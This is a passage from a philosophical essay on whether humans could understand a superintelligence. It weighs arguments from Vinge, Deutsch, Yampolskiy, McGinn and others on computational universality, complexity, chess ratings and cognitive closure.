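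Chimpanzees are a harder case for Hanson than goldfish. A chimpanzee that revises a belief when the evidence changes, or anticipates what a mistaken person will do, seems to have some capacity for abstraction, yet it still can't understand human affairs. The ability to think abstractly at all therefore cannot be the whole test. Hanson's argument also requires that human thought be general in a way that chimpanzee thought is not, and that no kind of thought be more general than ours. The physicist David Deutsch has defended a claim of this kind using the theory of computation.

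Vinge answered Hanson with intuitions, and acknowledged that several depended on assumptions about what superhumans would be like, particularly analogies with distributed computer systems. In his more level-headed picture, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human being. He described this picture in terms of Marvin Minsky's theory of the mind as a society of simpler agents, in which the self-aware part would be the agent at the top.

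People could talk to such a top agent more or less as equals, but it might be unable to explain its own best ideas, much as a person who recognises a friend's face cannot say how. The obstacle would then be the agent's lack of an explanation, not a threshold, because people could follow anything it told them. They might learn more by studying the lower levels directly, as neuroscientists study face recognition.

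Vinge also imagined a case with no conversation at all, in which people might not recognise their creation as an intelligence and might take it for another force of nature. He never gave up the stronger view. In a 2008 interview that David Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said that a goldfish could not understand what the two of them were doing that afternoon, and that he was probably more inclined than most people to think nobody could see beyond the singularity.

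### One kind of rational animal

Some transhumanists hope that technology will turn humans into a new and superior species. David Oderberg (2014), in *Could There Be A Superhuman Species?*, argues from the metaphysics of species that this is impossible. He follows Aristotle in classifying organisms by their form, which covers appearance, structure and characteristic function. In his view, genes and ancestry matter only through their effects on form. The human form is that of a rational animal, meaning one capable of abstract conceptual thought. He thinks this capacity brings language with it and underlies much else, such as moral life and planning.

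Oderberg's definition of a human doesn't require a human body. Oderberg imagines a creature called Glog, which has three heads full of liquid hydrogen, twelve tentacles and a spherical clay body. It feeds on helium and speaks in microwave pulses, but Oderberg counts it as human because it can reason. People could detect its speech with a microwave detector, and a suitable microscope would let them see the vibrating atoms that Glog sees instead of trees. If they still couldn't translate its language, the obstacle would be technical rather than one of principle.

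Oderberg then applies the scholastic maxim that having more or less of something never changes a thing's species. By this reasoning, a being that knew more or lived longer than people would only have more of what rational animals already have. He sees only two ways a being could be both superior to humans and different in kind. It could have reason without being an animal, as an angel would, or be neither an animal nor rational in the human sense, as God would. He does not think technology could produce either.

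It is unclear whether this covers machines. In a footnote, Oderberg discusses "uploads", people whose minds have been transferred to silicon. He argues that an upload would still need sense organs and some sort of body to function as a person, so it would have the basic features of an animal and would remain one of us. But an upload starts out as a human being. A machine designed from scratch fits his scheme badly, because he defines animals as living things with metabolism, reproduction and the like. A computer has no metabolism in the ordinary sense, and because it is made of matter, it is not an angel either. Oderberg would have to broaden his definition of "animal" to include it or accept a kind of reasoner that his scheme leaves out.

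This choice matters little for the chimpanzee analogy. Oderberg expects people to be able to communicate with Glog because it reasons and inhabits the same world, and a reasoning machine would do both. The problem is that the maxim is a rule for classifying things, and two members of one kind can be very far apart. Oderberg accepts that a superhuman might exceed ordinary humans by much larger factors than separate one breed of dog from another. He also concedes that people might not be "smart enough to decipher what Glog is saying". That point, a technicality in an argument about species, is premise 4 of the argument about superintelligence.

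A difference of degree can also make a task impossible. An animal that can hold only three items in memory can never detect the pattern ABAB, however philosophers classify the animal. Oderberg's theology, moreover, includes a form of knowledge higher than human reasoning. He writes that an omniscient being would not need to draw inferences, because it would already know how everything is connected. But he thinks nobody could build anything with a form of knowledge higher than ours.

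### Thresholds that nobody can see

A chimpanzee that somehow listed its own mental shortcomings would not put grammar on the list. Humans, by the same reasoning, may lack an ability whose absence they cannot notice. This is a fair reply to anyone who is confident that no further threshold exists, but it gives no reason to expect one. In terms of probability, an observation changes the odds of a hypothesis by the ratio

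P(observation | hypothesis true) / P(observation | hypothesis false).

If people would notice nothing missing whether or not a further threshold existed, the probability of their noticing nothing is 1 in both cases. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the observation doesn't change the odds that a threshold exists, and any evidence for or against one has to come from elsewhere.

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on an internet forum, points out that the analogy relies on a single pair of species and considers others. Chimpanzees live alongside lions and leopards, which the post takes to be less intelligent, but do not dominate them. The big cats sometimes kill them. The post infers that humans dominate other animals because of a qualitative divide, and not simply because humans are more intelligent. It leaves open whether a similar divide will separate people from machines, and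 its author had seen no reason to be, say, 90 per cent confident that one will. One reader replied that a species either accumulates knowledge or does not, so machines could differ from humans only in speed. Another thought that nobody knows where the next threshold is.

Other readers listed things that machines might do and humans cannot do at all. A program could copy itself along with everything it had learned. It could also read and change its own code, and it would not have to age. These are changes from zero to one in Vinding's sense, and they might greatly affect who holds power. Yet people have no trouble understanding what it means to copy a mind, so a being can understand an ability it lacks completely. A chimpanzee cannot understand the human abilities it lacks, because it also lacks the capacity to understand them.

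In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave a more direct reason to expect that humans lack some abilities. Some people with otherwise normal intelligence have a specific deficit, such as congenital amusia, which leaves them unable to recognise or hum a simple tune. Bostrom concluded that normal human talents depend on specialised brain circuits as well as on general brainpower. If so, there may be talents that no human has, because no human brain contains the circuits for them. A mind with such talents might do far better than people at important tasks while using no more computing power than a human brain.

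Bostrom's argument supports premise 3 well. Evolution gave humans the circuits that helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, and it would be surprising if these included everything useful for designing software or proving theorems. The argument gives weaker support to premise 4. People with amusia can read about harmony, learn that an octave doubles a note's frequency, and check a score for wrong notes. They don't hear a melody as others do, and they lack the speed and ease of people who can hear it. If an unrealised talent is like this, people without it would be slow and clumsy in its field and unable to imagine having it, but they could still follow an explanation.

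### How far apart are two minds?

Premise 3 compares two distances between minds, so it needs a scale that covers both. In *My Childhood Role Model*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky drew intelligence as a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and a lot of empty space to the right. He called the everyday scale, which runs only from the village idiot to Einstein, parochial. If his longer line is accurate, there is plenty of room for another step as large as the one from chimpanzee to human.

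Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) gives the reasons for drawing the line this way. It argues that on any objective measure, such as number of neurons, brain structure, amount of evolutionary work or performance on tasks, the gap between mice and chimpanzees is immense and the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial.

Neuron count is the easiest of these to check. A mouse has about 70 million neurons. A great ape has some 400 times as many as a mouse, while a human has only three times as many as an ape. Humans are close to one another on this measure, but apes are close to humans too, even though the step from ape to human produced science. An African elephant has more neurons than any of them because its cerebellum is enormous. Neuron counts may help to explain intelligence, but they are a poor measure of it.

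Vinding describes a numerical version of the scale, on which Einstein scores 100, the average human 98, the village idiot 90, a chimpanzee 60 and a rat 30. A machine at 140 would then be as far above Einstein as Einstein is above a chimpanzee. But nobody measured these numbers. Someone who agreed with the order could just as well put chimpanzees at 2, the village idiot at 3, the average human at 50 and Einstein at 100, and then nearly all the distance would be among humans. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* uses no formal unit and instead compares the human range with other intervals, such as the gap between a mouse and a human.

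AI Impacts also notes that some people use Yudkowsky's picture to predict that AI will pass quickly from the village idiot's level to Einstein's. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long this would take, but that doesn't settle how far AI could surpass Einstein.

In a 2017 essay, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions and can't be placed on a single line, so the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He challenged readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them an octopus, a parrot and a blue whale. No scientist has a measure that would do this. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but is dim in other respects. Kelly expected machines to have similarly uneven abilities. He compared them to aeroplanes, which fly with fixed wings and propellers, as no animal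 does, and which he would call different from birds, not better.

His objection is partly right, and an example with invented scores shows which part. Suppose there are only two mental abilities, and each can be scored out of ten.

| | Proving theorems | Reading faces | Average, equal weights | Average, faces weighted three times as heavily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
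| Human | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 6.25 |
| Machine | 10 | 8 | 9.0 | 8.50 |

The machine is better than the human at both abilities, so it scores higher whatever the weights. "Smarter than humans" therefore has a clear meaning here, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires superiority in practically every field, relies on the same idea. But the size of the lead depends on the weights. With equal weights, the machine is 3.5 points above the human and the human is 3 points above the chimpanzee, so premise 3 is true. With the other weights, the gaps are 2.25 and 2.5 points, so premise 3 is false, even though the abilities of the three minds are the same.

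Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that any single score for general intelligence depends on arbitrary choices. They define general intelligence as the degree to which a mind can use information to reach many different goals in many different environments. Because there are so many possible goals and environments, they argue, for each way of measuring intelligence that gives one result, there will be an equally plausible way that gives a very different one. They accept that some comparisons hold on almost any plausible measure, such as that a chess program is narrower than a human. They also expect AI to be "strange", with superhuman ability in some areas and errors in others that few humans would make. A strange intelligence might be as far beyond people in one field as people are beyond chimpanzees, but worse than people in another.

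Kelly had two further reasons to doubt that machines could far surpass humans at everything. He thought that every mind must make trade-offs, so a general one will always do worse than specialists at their own jobs. This may be true of a single mechanism, but a large system can contain many specialists and use each one when needed, as a person uses a calculator. He also argued that no physical quantity is infinite, and asked why humans could not already be at or near the maximum of intelligence. But Premise 3 requires only one more step of a certain size, not infinite intelligence. Human brains also evolved under limits that a machine would not share, since a baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis and an adult's brain has to run on about 20 watts. It would be a remarkable coincidence if those limits had stopped evolution just where physics would have stopped any mind.

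### What chess ratings can show

Chess is one of the few fields with an agreed numerical scale on which people and machines can both appear. In the Elo system the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If the weaker player is *D* points behind, that player's expected share of the points is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)),

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. For a gap of 700 points, 10^(700/400) is about 56.2, so *E* is 1/57.2, or about 1.7 per cent. Over a thousand games, the weaker player could expect some 17 points, perhaps from 34 draws and no wins.

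Vinding uses these ratings to test Yudkowsky's picture, in which most of the distance should lie above the best human. A beginner starts at around 300, an "expert" has between 2000 and 2199, and the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Vinding cites estimates that the best possible machine would have about 3600. That is about 700 points above Carlsen's rating, which is itself about 2,600 points above a beginner's. The gap between Carlsen and the best possible machine would be similar to the gap between an expert and Carlsen. Vinding adds that computers needed more than four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to get from beating a novice in the 1950s to beating the world champion in 1997.

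The figure of 3600 was probably too low, or belongs to a different scale from human ratings. By 2025, lists that rank chess programs by their games against each other had rated the leading engine, Stockfish, above 3600. The strongest engines hardly ever play rated games against people, so a rating on such a list may not mean the same as a human one. An extra hundred points or so would not undermine Vinding's comparison.

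A bigger problem is that chess skill has a ceiling. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and a player who never makes a mistake cannot improve, however intelligent. An ordinary adult can learn never to lose at noughts and crosses, so a superintelligence would draw every game against that adult, and their results would give them equal Elo ratings. A small gap at the top of the scale may therefore reflect the limits of the game more than the players' relative intelligence. Science and engineering have no such ceiling, or at least nobody knows that they have reached one.

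Ratings also reflect both talent and practice. Much of the gap between a beginner and a champion comes from thousands of hours of study, including study of other people's old games. A beginner rated 300 can gain many hundreds of points with the same brain. Yudkowsky's line was about differences between minds, so the wide range of human ratings is weaker evidence against it than it appears. Vinding himself acknowledges that chess is a limited game that does not represent all abilities.

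A chimpanzee has no Elo rating because it cannot learn the rules of chess. The Elo scale can therefore measure the distance from Carlsen to Stockfish, but not the step from chimpanzees to humans, to which premise 3 compares it. People would be in the chimpanzee's position if machines could play a game whose rules no person could learn. A game with a billion-page rulebook would not qualify, because people could still look up each rule as they needed it.

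## Whether human thought can reach anything that any mind can think

People can look up rules they do not remember and work through on paper what they cannot hold in their heads. David Deutsch thinks this lets them follow any mind at all. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch considers the worry that artificial minds might become so good at thinking that humans would be to them as insects are to humans. He rejects it with an argument that has five steps when written out in full:

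1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. A universal computer can emulate any other computer, which means reproducing its computations step by step.
3. The human brain is a universal computer.
4. Humans can therefore think anything that a machine can think, unless they lack the speed or the memory.
5. Technology can supply the missing speed and memory.

If this is right, any gap in intelligence, however large, is only a gap in resources and need not prevent understanding.

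### What a universal computer is

A pocket calculator can do arithmetic but cannot play chess. A laptop can do both because it reads its instructions from memory, so people can make it do something new by writing a program. Alan Turing worked out the principle in 1936. He described an imaginary machine that moves along a paper tape, reads one symbol at a time, and follows a fixed table of rules about what to write and which way to move. Each table makes a different machine. Turing found a table for a machine that can imitate any of the others step by step, if its tape begins with a description of the machine to be imitated.

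Universality is the ability of a computer, given enough time and memory, to carry out any computation that another can. A small set of basic operations is enough. A machine with no instruction for multiplying can still find 8 × 7 by adding eight sevens, which is slower but gives the same answer. Some universal Turing machines have fewer than two dozen rules, according to *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025). The paper also explains why we shouldn't expect a more powerful kind of computer. By the Church-Turing thesis, which most computer scientists accept, a Turing machine can carry out any procedure that consists of following definite rules, so a universal machine can already perform every possible computation.

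Simpler machines do have a limited range. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and no tape. It cannot check whether the brackets match in formulas of every length. To do so, it would have to count the open brackets, and that count can exceed its number of states.

In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) used the contrast between finite automata and Turing machines to argue against the idea that future machines would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs. Turing machines are far more powerful than finite automata, but no kind of machine is that far above Turing machines. Above a certain threshold, every machine can simulate every other, and they differ only in speed. Aaronson concluded that people could still understand the history made by much faster minds by "playing it in extreme slow motion". If those minds ran ten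 thousand times faster than ours, replaying one day of their history would take about 27 years.

### Whether the brain qualifies

Nobody has proved that thinking is computation. *Will AI Succeed?* defends the idea by pointing out that computability is a mathematical notion, so only a mathematical argument could show that some part of cognition is not computable, and no such argument has been generally accepted. That doesn't make the idea true, but the brain is a physical object, and as far as anyone knows, a computer with enough time could simulate any physical object. Theorists have described "hypercomputers" that would exceed Aaronson's ceiling, but nobody knows how to build one.

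The claim that the brain is universal needs a small correction. *The end of radical concept nativism* notes that Turing designed his model to capture what a human can compute, and that many people master programming languages that are provably universal. But a universal machine must never run out of memory, and a brain quickly does. In *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an internet forum thread, one reader objected that humans cannot have jumped to universality because there is no jump to infinity. Another replied that people can make more memory whenever they need it. That seems right, but it means that the universal computer is a person with a supply of paper rather than a brain alone.

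### Following the rules without understanding

A patient ten-year-old who has learned the two dozen rules of a universal Turing machine could run a superintelligence's program by hand. Given a very long tape containing the program and a physics problem, the child would write out the solution after an extremely long time. But the child would only have copied and changed single symbols, and would have learned no physics.

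The philosopher John Searle described a similar case, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in fluent Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle concluded that no computer understands anything merely by running a program. The case is a problem for Deutsch even if Searle's conclusion is wrong. Perhaps the man, the rulebook and the paper together form a system that understands Chinese, but the man himself still doesn't.

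A reader in the forum thread gave the example of the Ackermann function, which takes two whole numbers and grows so fast that its value for 4 and 2 already has 19,729 digits. With unlimited time and paper, the reader could compute its value for 5 and 5, but could not fit the result into their understanding of the world. People can also understand something they can't compute, since a student can see why the function grows so fast without ever working out a large value.

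The claim that "humans can think anything that a machine can think" is therefore ambiguous. The theory of computation shows that a person with enough paper could carry out the steps of any machine's thought, but not that the person would have the thought. Deutsch himself reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create explanations, and the child with the tape does not create any.

In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch separates the two issues, calling one a matter of hardware and the other a matter of software. He guesses that somebody could give an ape a fully human intellect by making intricate changes to its neurons, although he thinks this would be highly immoral. If he is right, an ape's brain has adequate hardware and lacks only the program. Since apes do not understand human affairs, adequate hardware is not enough for understanding, and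 Deutsch needs a second claim about what human minds can learn.

### Universal explainers

That second claim is that people are universal explainers, able to explain anything that can be explained. Deutsch defends it in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, which the forum thread quotes at length. He is answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. If Rees means that brains are too slow or have too little memory, Deutsch replies, people can use computers, as they have long used pencil and paper. If Rees means that people lack some quality of mind that no computer could supply, Deutsch says he is claiming that the world is not explicable, which is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

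The second half of this reply is weak. Fire has a chemical explanation that no chimpanzee can follow, and nobody thinks fire is therefore supernatural. A thing can be explicable to one kind of mind and not to another. Deutsch would answer that chimpanzees explain nothing, and that a mind either can explain or cannot. But his disagreement with Rees is about whether the ability to explain comes in degrees. Elsewhere in the book, Deutsch calls it "conceivable" that there are several levels of universality between a thinking machine and a universal explainer, though he assumes "tentatively" that there are not.

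In the interview, Deutsch considers a more specific version of Rees's idea, that extraterrestrials might have brain hardware adapted to concepts that humans cannot form. He argues that any such hardware would be one part of a brain and would exchange electrical and chemical signals with the other parts. An artificial device that computed the same signals could do the same job, so a person fitted with one would gain the ability. This would also answer Bostrom's suggestion that humans lack the circuits for some talents. But it partly supports Rees, because a person who needs an implant to grasp an idea could not have grasped it from a patient explanation.

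Patel asked whether all humans are universal explainers. Between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people cannot add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch thought people at that level could learn to explain quantum computing, unless they had brain damage. He compared them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it, and said some would have to learn a whole culture as well. Patel thought it simpler to suppose that people differ in ability, and noted that identical twins raised apart have similar IQ scores. Deutsch suggested that adoptive parents might be responding to some trait nobody has measured. He could say the same about almost any result from twin studies, so Patel's explanation is more convincing. But differences in ability between people do not show that some explanations are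 beyond everyone, and the chimpanzee analogy is about what the most capable humans could understand.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a paper about explaining what happens inside neural networks, states a similar claim as a conjecture. Its "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" is that humans can understand everything that matters to the behaviour of a broad class of intelligent systems. The conjecture is false if such systems use "alien concepts", which affect what a machine does but can't be understood by any human. A weaker version is that humans can understand most but not all of the behaviour. The history of science gives some support to the weaker version, since humans developed quantum theory with brains that evolved for life in small groups. Nobody has a comparably strong argument for the full conjecture, and it is rejected by philosophers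 who believe in cognitive closure, the idea that a type of mind may be unable to form the concepts it needs to grasp some truth.

### A trillion steps

Suppose that Deutsch is right and every step of a machine's reasoning is within human reach. The number of steps could still be a problem. Imagine that a superintelligence supports a conclusion with an argument of a trillion steps, each simple enough for a schoolchild to check. A person who checked one step a second and never slept would need 10¹² seconds. A year has about 3.156 × 10⁷ seconds, so the time in years is

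10¹² / (3.156 × 10⁷) ≈ 31,700.

A person checking an argument of a trillion steps would have had to start during the last ice age to finish today. A computer that checked a billion steps a second would finish in about 17 minutes. With one step to a line and 50 lines to a page, the argument would fill 50 million books of 400 pages each. A person who made one mistake in every million steps would make about a million mistakes in checking the whole argument.

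It would be strange to call an argument comprehensible if a person would need 31,700 years to get to the end of it. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson argues that some differences in quantity are so vast that they should count as differences in quality, such as the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

Complexity theory, the subject of that essay, studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, *n*. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the school method takes roughly *n*² steps, which is a million when *n* is 1,000. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps would need about 10³⁰¹ steps for the same *n*. Neither a computer nor a superintelligence could finish that many before the stars burn out.

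The theory also distinguishes finding an answer from checking one. Aaronson recounts a 1956 letter from Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann about the search for proofs. A computer can always look for a proof of *n* symbols by trying every string of that length, but there are about 2ⁿ of them. Checking a given proof is much quicker. The P versus NP problem is whether every answer that can be checked quickly can also be found quickly. Nearly all complexity theorists assume the answer is no. If it were yes, Aaronson remarks, it would be as if everyone who could appreciate a great symphony could also compose one.

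A superintelligence might therefore be far better than people at finding proofs, designs and theories, but people could still check and follow many of the results. Chimpanzees, by contrast, can neither find a proof nor follow one. The trillion-step argument is out of people's reach because of its length.

### When a long argument has a short version

Adding the whole numbers from 1 to a trillion one at a time takes about a trillion steps. But the first and last numbers add up to 1,000,000,000,001, the second and second-last add up to the same, and there are half a trillion such pairs, so a single multiplication gives the total. A reader who sees the pairs also knows why the total is right, which someone who had done all the additions might not. Human understanding depends heavily on this kind of compression, so people might be able to understand a machine's conclusion even if its argument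 is very long.

Machines would need compression too. Physicists can predict how a gas will expand without following a single molecule. Li (2026) argues in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* that any agent with limited memory, computing power and energy has to understand the world this way, by treating vast numbers of detailed states as the same. A superintelligence would be such an agent, so it would presumably have summaries of its own reasoning, and it might share them. But a summary that fits easily into its memory could still be much too long for a person.

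In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), Stephen Wolfram, who created the Wolfram Language, takes a middle position between Deutsch and Rees. He thinks universality is a low threshold that many natural systems reach. He also thinks many processes are "computationally irreducible", which means the only general way to find out what they will do is to go through every step. Brains are bad at this, partly because human working memory holds only five to seven items. Instead, they find "pockets" of regularity where they can skip ahead, and Wolfram regards concepts and scientific laws as collections of these pockets.

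Wolfram thinks a bigger brain would find and hold more of them. Human languages have some 30,000 common words, and a bigger brain might use millions. It might also see connections between distant fields that nobody could notice without knowing both. He expects that such a mind could give people a rough version of its ideas, but that they might miss many of its abstractions, like a dog that hears a conversation about philosophy and catches only the occasional "sit". However, he also reports that most higher abstractions do not feel different in structure once he has understood them. People learning the Wolfram Language often spend months or years on particular cases, then pick up the general idea quite quickly. Universal computation is also an abstract idea, and although it appeared very late in history, it is now easy to explain.

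If a process is irreducible, a superintelligence has no shortcut either. It can run the process faster, but it has no insight to pass on. If a short explanation exists, people can probably learn it. The difficult cases are in between, where an explanation is far shorter than the full computation but still too long for any human to take in. Nobody knows how common these cases are.

### Yampolskiy's impossibility argument

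In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) claims to show that such cases must exist. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation is both fully accurate and comprehensible, and incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation. One of his examples is a neural network that weighs a hundred facts about a person to decide on a mortgage. Listing all hundred facts and the network's weights would be accurate but of little use. Mentioning only the two most important facts would be easy to follow but would leave out 98 others that affected the decision.

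He supports the general claim with several mathematical results. The results are sound, but he gets from them to human understanding mostly by analogy.

| What mathematicians have proved | What Yampolskiy infers |
|---|---|
| Some strings of symbols have no shorter description | Some decisions have no explanation simpler than the whole model |
| In any consistent formal system that covers basic arithmetic and has a checkable list of axioms, some true statements have no proof | Some decisions have no explanation |
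| Simple automata cannot recognise some languages that more complex ones can | People cannot comprehend some explanations that a superintelligence would give |
| A set of states cannot match a larger finite set one to one | People cannot fully understand a mind with many more possible states than their own |

The first result comes from counting strings of zeros and ones. There are 2ⁿ strings of length *n* but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so at least one string of length *n* has no shorter code of its own. Fewer than one in 500 can be shortened by ten or more digits. But strings that can't be shortened look random, whereas a good decision about a mortgage reflects regularities in how people repay debts. An explanation can also be accurate and useful without being complete, as when an applicant learns that a higher income would have reversed the decision. Yampolskiy's standard of 100 per cent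 accuracy excludes such explanations, and he accepts that by the same standard people cannot explain how they recognise a face.

The second result is Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It limits machines as much as people, because neither can prove a statement in a system that contains no proof of it. Also, a decision is the outcome of a finite series of steps, not a theorem, and a record of those steps would show how it came about. Yampolskiy does not claim that his translation of decisions into mathematical conjectures preserves their meaning. Unless it does, it is hard to see what the theorem shows about explanations of real decisions.

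The result about automata would be decisive if humans were the simpler kind of machine. Yampolskiy writes that people are "not in the same class of automata" as a superintelligence, but he grants that in theory, given infinite time, they are. His real argument is about resources. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory, and a machine that could hold a trillion would, for practical purposes, seem to have infinite memory. The fourth result is also about size. If fully understanding a mind means having a separate mental state for each of its states, then humans cannot fully understand a larger mind, but by that standard physicists cannot fully understand a jar of gas either.

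He also predicts that people could not understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored so high. But an IQ score ranks a person against other people. On the usual scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a score of 250 is ten standard deviations above the average, and fewer than one person in 10²³ would reach it. Nobody has found a concept that requires such a score, and the scale gives no reason to think one exists.

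Yampolskiy and Deutsch therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both accept that people could in theory carry out any computation, and that a superintelligence would differ from them only in speed and memory. Yampolskiy has not proved that people would fail to understand a superintelligence, but he is right that this difference could be large enough to make them fail.

### What groups can understand

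Groups can manage systems too complex for any one person, as Hanson pointed out, and they could also divide up a long argument. A million people could each check a million steps of the trillion-step argument. Working without a break at one step a second, they would finish in less than 12 days. Two people could check each step independently, which would catch most of the mistakes.

At the end, the group would have good reason to believe the conclusion, but perhaps nobody in it could say why it is true. Building an airliner is different. No engineer knows everything about the metal in the turbine blades, the flight software and the wing, but specialists understand each part, and other engineers understand how the parts fit together. Hanson's point works well for systems like this, which people can divide into parts with fairly simple connections.

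Groups help less when the insight lies in the connections. If an idea depends on seeing a likeness between two theories, and each theory takes a lifetime to learn, specialists in the two theories may never notice it, however often they meet. Wolfram's bigger brain would have its greatest advantage in such cases. Adding members also does not supply an ability they all lack, just as a million chimpanzees could not check one line of algebra. Groups can therefore extend human understanding a long way if people can follow the individual steps, but they cannot help with a concept that no human can form.

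### When machines supply the speed and memory

The last step of Deutsch's argument is that technology can equalise speed and memory between people and machines. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, he told Patel, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a human brain's memory and speed so easily. Pen and paper are certainly not enough, because a large computer can perform 10¹⁸ operations in a second, and a person doing one a second would need about 32 billion years to complete them, more than twice the age of the universe.

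Deutsch quotes a remark he attributes to Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." One reader in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* replied that the understanding then belongs to Einstein and the pencil together. The reader added that it matters whether the important results return to the person's brain, so that the person can keep reasoning with them. For example, a physicist who uses a computer to solve an equation understands a bridge if she sees from the solution why it shakes, but not if she receives only the message "the bridge is safe", even if the computer's reasoning was perfect.

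The same reader accepted that a person whose brain slowly gained new parts, until the parts felt like the person's own mind, could understand anything. But the later self might be unable to explain its ideas to the earlier one, just as an adult cannot explain to a kindergartner what group theory has to do with semiconductors. If the new parts did nearly all the thinking, people could reasonably disagree about whether the result was still human.

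Vinge's claim was only about unaugmented people, so Deutsch's argument, which relies on giving people more speed and memory, does not refute it. People who keep the brains they have can understand only what they can learn in a lifetime, so they could follow only the parts of a superintelligence's thinking that have a short enough explanation.

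## Concepts and experiences that humans might be unable to have

Even a short explanation doesn't help a listener who cannot form the concepts it uses. Nobody can explain a budget deficit to a chimpanzee, for example. Several philosophers think that there are also concepts humans cannot form, even with unlimited time, paper and computing power.

### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn (1989) introduced the term "cognitive closure" in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. Monkeys cannot grasp electrons, for example, but electrons are no less real or natural for that. Closure varies between types of mind, so a monkey may grasp things that a rat cannot, and a human may grasp things that a monkey cannot. McGinn thought we should not expect this series to end with a species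 that can grasp everything.

He illustrated this with the kind of mind David Hume mistakenly thought humans have, in which every idea is a copy of something perceived. Such a mind could watch sugar dissolve in water and wonder why, but it would never find out, because the explanation involves molecules, which it cannot perceive and therefore cannot think about.

McGinn believes that humans are in this position with consciousness. He argues that some natural property of the brain must explain how it produces experience, but people cannot learn through introspection how their experiences depend on the brain, and when they examine a brain, they find only more physical properties. He later proposed that people fail to explain this because they understand things by dividing them into simple elements and finding laws for how the elements combine, and they cannot understand conscious states as combinations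 of brain parts.

Jerry Fodor and Noam Chomsky defended more general versions of the idea. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis describe and then criticise these versions in *The end of science?* (2020). Fodor held that every finite mind has a built-in structure that limits what it can represent, so there must be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not equipped to solve. He attributes science to a "science-forming faculty" that is part of human biology, and calls it a truism that this faculty has limits.

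Fodor's argument applies to machines as much as to people. If he is right, there would also be thoughts that a superintelligence could not think, and some of them might be thoughts that humans have every day. But a built-in structure need not limit a system in the way he supposes. A universal computer has a fixed structure, yet given enough memory it can carry out any computation. Human concepts may or may not be as open-ended, and the fact that brains have a structure does not settle the question. Chomsky's truism is safer but not very informative, because a limit could lie far beyond anything people would need in order to understand a superintelligence.

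### The argument from other animals

All three philosophers rely to some degree on comparing humans with other species. Deutsch attacked the popular version of this comparison, Martin Rees's remark about chimpanzees and quantum theory. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* defends Rees on the grounds that humans evolved to reproduce, not to understand black holes.

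*What Can We Know About That Which We Cannot Even Imagine?*, by the physicist David Wolpert (2022), develops the comparison furthest. In an extract from a shorter version that the Santa Fe Institute published, he suspects that his dog cannot imagine that its food can is made from processed rocks, or that machines produce the white lines that slowly lengthen across the sky. He also considers the paramecium, a single-celled organism that cannot conceive of a question. Wolpert worries that humans may lack some ability as basic as asking questions, and so may not notice that anything is missing, whereas McGinn's imaginary mind at least notices that it lacks an answer.

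People might reply that language and mathematics set them apart from dogs and paramecia. Wolpert thinks that human language is severely limited, and he asks whether mathematics is too, since people ultimately formulate it in language. Language is limited in at least one precise sense. Any description is a finite string of symbols, and someone could in principle list all such strings by length, with those of equal length in alphabetical order. Georg Cantor proved that no list can include every real number. Most real numbers therefore have no description of their own in any given language.

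But Cantor stated and proved this in human language, and students learn the proof in an afternoon. People can know general truths about things they cannot describe one by one. A superintelligence that also worked with finite strings of symbols would have the same limit, so this limit does not put humans below it.

A bigger problem with the argument from animals is that no other species has science or a language like ours, so the comparison shows what happens to minds without them. Extending the pattern to humans means assuming that science and such a language make no decisive difference. To show how that assumption could be wrong, Boudry and colleagues imagine extraterrestrial anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors notice that humans evolved among slow, medium-sized objects in weak gravity, and predict that humans will never understand curved space-time or quantum physics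 unless their biology changes. Human biology has changed little since then, and physicists understand both. The visitors were wrong about where the limit lay, though there may still be one.

### Truths that nobody could translate

Donald Davidson thought that the idea of a completely alien set of concepts makes no sense. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973) treats a conceptual scheme, the set of concepts through which people organise their experience, as shared by speakers who can translate each other's languages. Beings with a completely different scheme would then say mostly true things in a language that nobody could translate into ours.

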